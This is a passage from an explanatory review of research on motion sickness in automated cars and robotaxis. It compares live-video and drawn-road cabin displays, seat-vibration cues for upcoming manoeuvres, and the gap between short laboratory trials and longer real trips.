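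Huang and colleagues tested a design closer to a robotaxi's cabin screen. Fifteen people sat in the back of a car with the windows curtained and read text on a large screen. Placing the text over live video of the road reduced the average sickness score by 36%, from 14.3 with a blank background to 9.2. A drawn road that bent and moved with the car did not reduce sickness significantly. The researchers suspect this was partly because of the drawing's vivid colours and its delay of about 40 milliseconds.

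In their second experiment, ten people played a game on the screen. The researchers improved the drawn road and added a symbol that started flashing three seconds before a turn or slowdown. They report that the combination reduced sickness significantly, but readers can't calculate the size of the effect because the paper gives what is evidently a game score in place of the sickness rating without any cues. Game scores averaged 1,561 with the road alone and 1,236 with both, so watching for the symbol apparently distracted people from the game. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not yet meet the standard for formal publication.

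### Looking down or getting ready

A pedestrian display and a motion cue can work against each other. The passenger has to look at the display to learn why the car is stopping, which may mean looking down just as the car brakes. A seat vibration prepares her without using her eyes, but she can't learn from it that the car is stopping for a child.

A car could signal planned manoeuvres with a vibration and show the reason on a screen for anyone who wants it. The vibration might also prompt a passenger to look up at the road and see a pedestrian directly. The 2024 car trial couldn't test this because its participants had no view outside.

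The display itself might reduce sickness if it showed the road moving in step with the car. Live video seems more promising than a drawing, at least on Huang's evidence, and would also show real pedestrians. But delays matter, and in the earlier example of a smoothed display, each figure lagged by 0.23 seconds, nearly six times the delay that Huang and colleagues blamed for their drawing's poor result.

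At least one study, *Bumpy Ride?* (2025), has measured both sickness and perceived safety in a moving vehicle, along with trust and workload. Sessions stopped if a participant became nauseous. But the study compared ways of controlling a headset, and no study appears to have measured both sickness and perceived safety for a pedestrian display. Reuten and colleagues suggest that cues about upcoming manoeuvres could increase trust as well as reduce sickness, but they did not measure trust.

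Most experiments on pedestrian displays could not have detected the problem, because their participants sat still and watched rides lasting from under a minute to about eight minutes. In Tu's trial, sickness was worst in the eleventh and twelfth minutes. A display could therefore get high safety ratings in the laboratory and still make passengers ill on an ordinary trip across a city.
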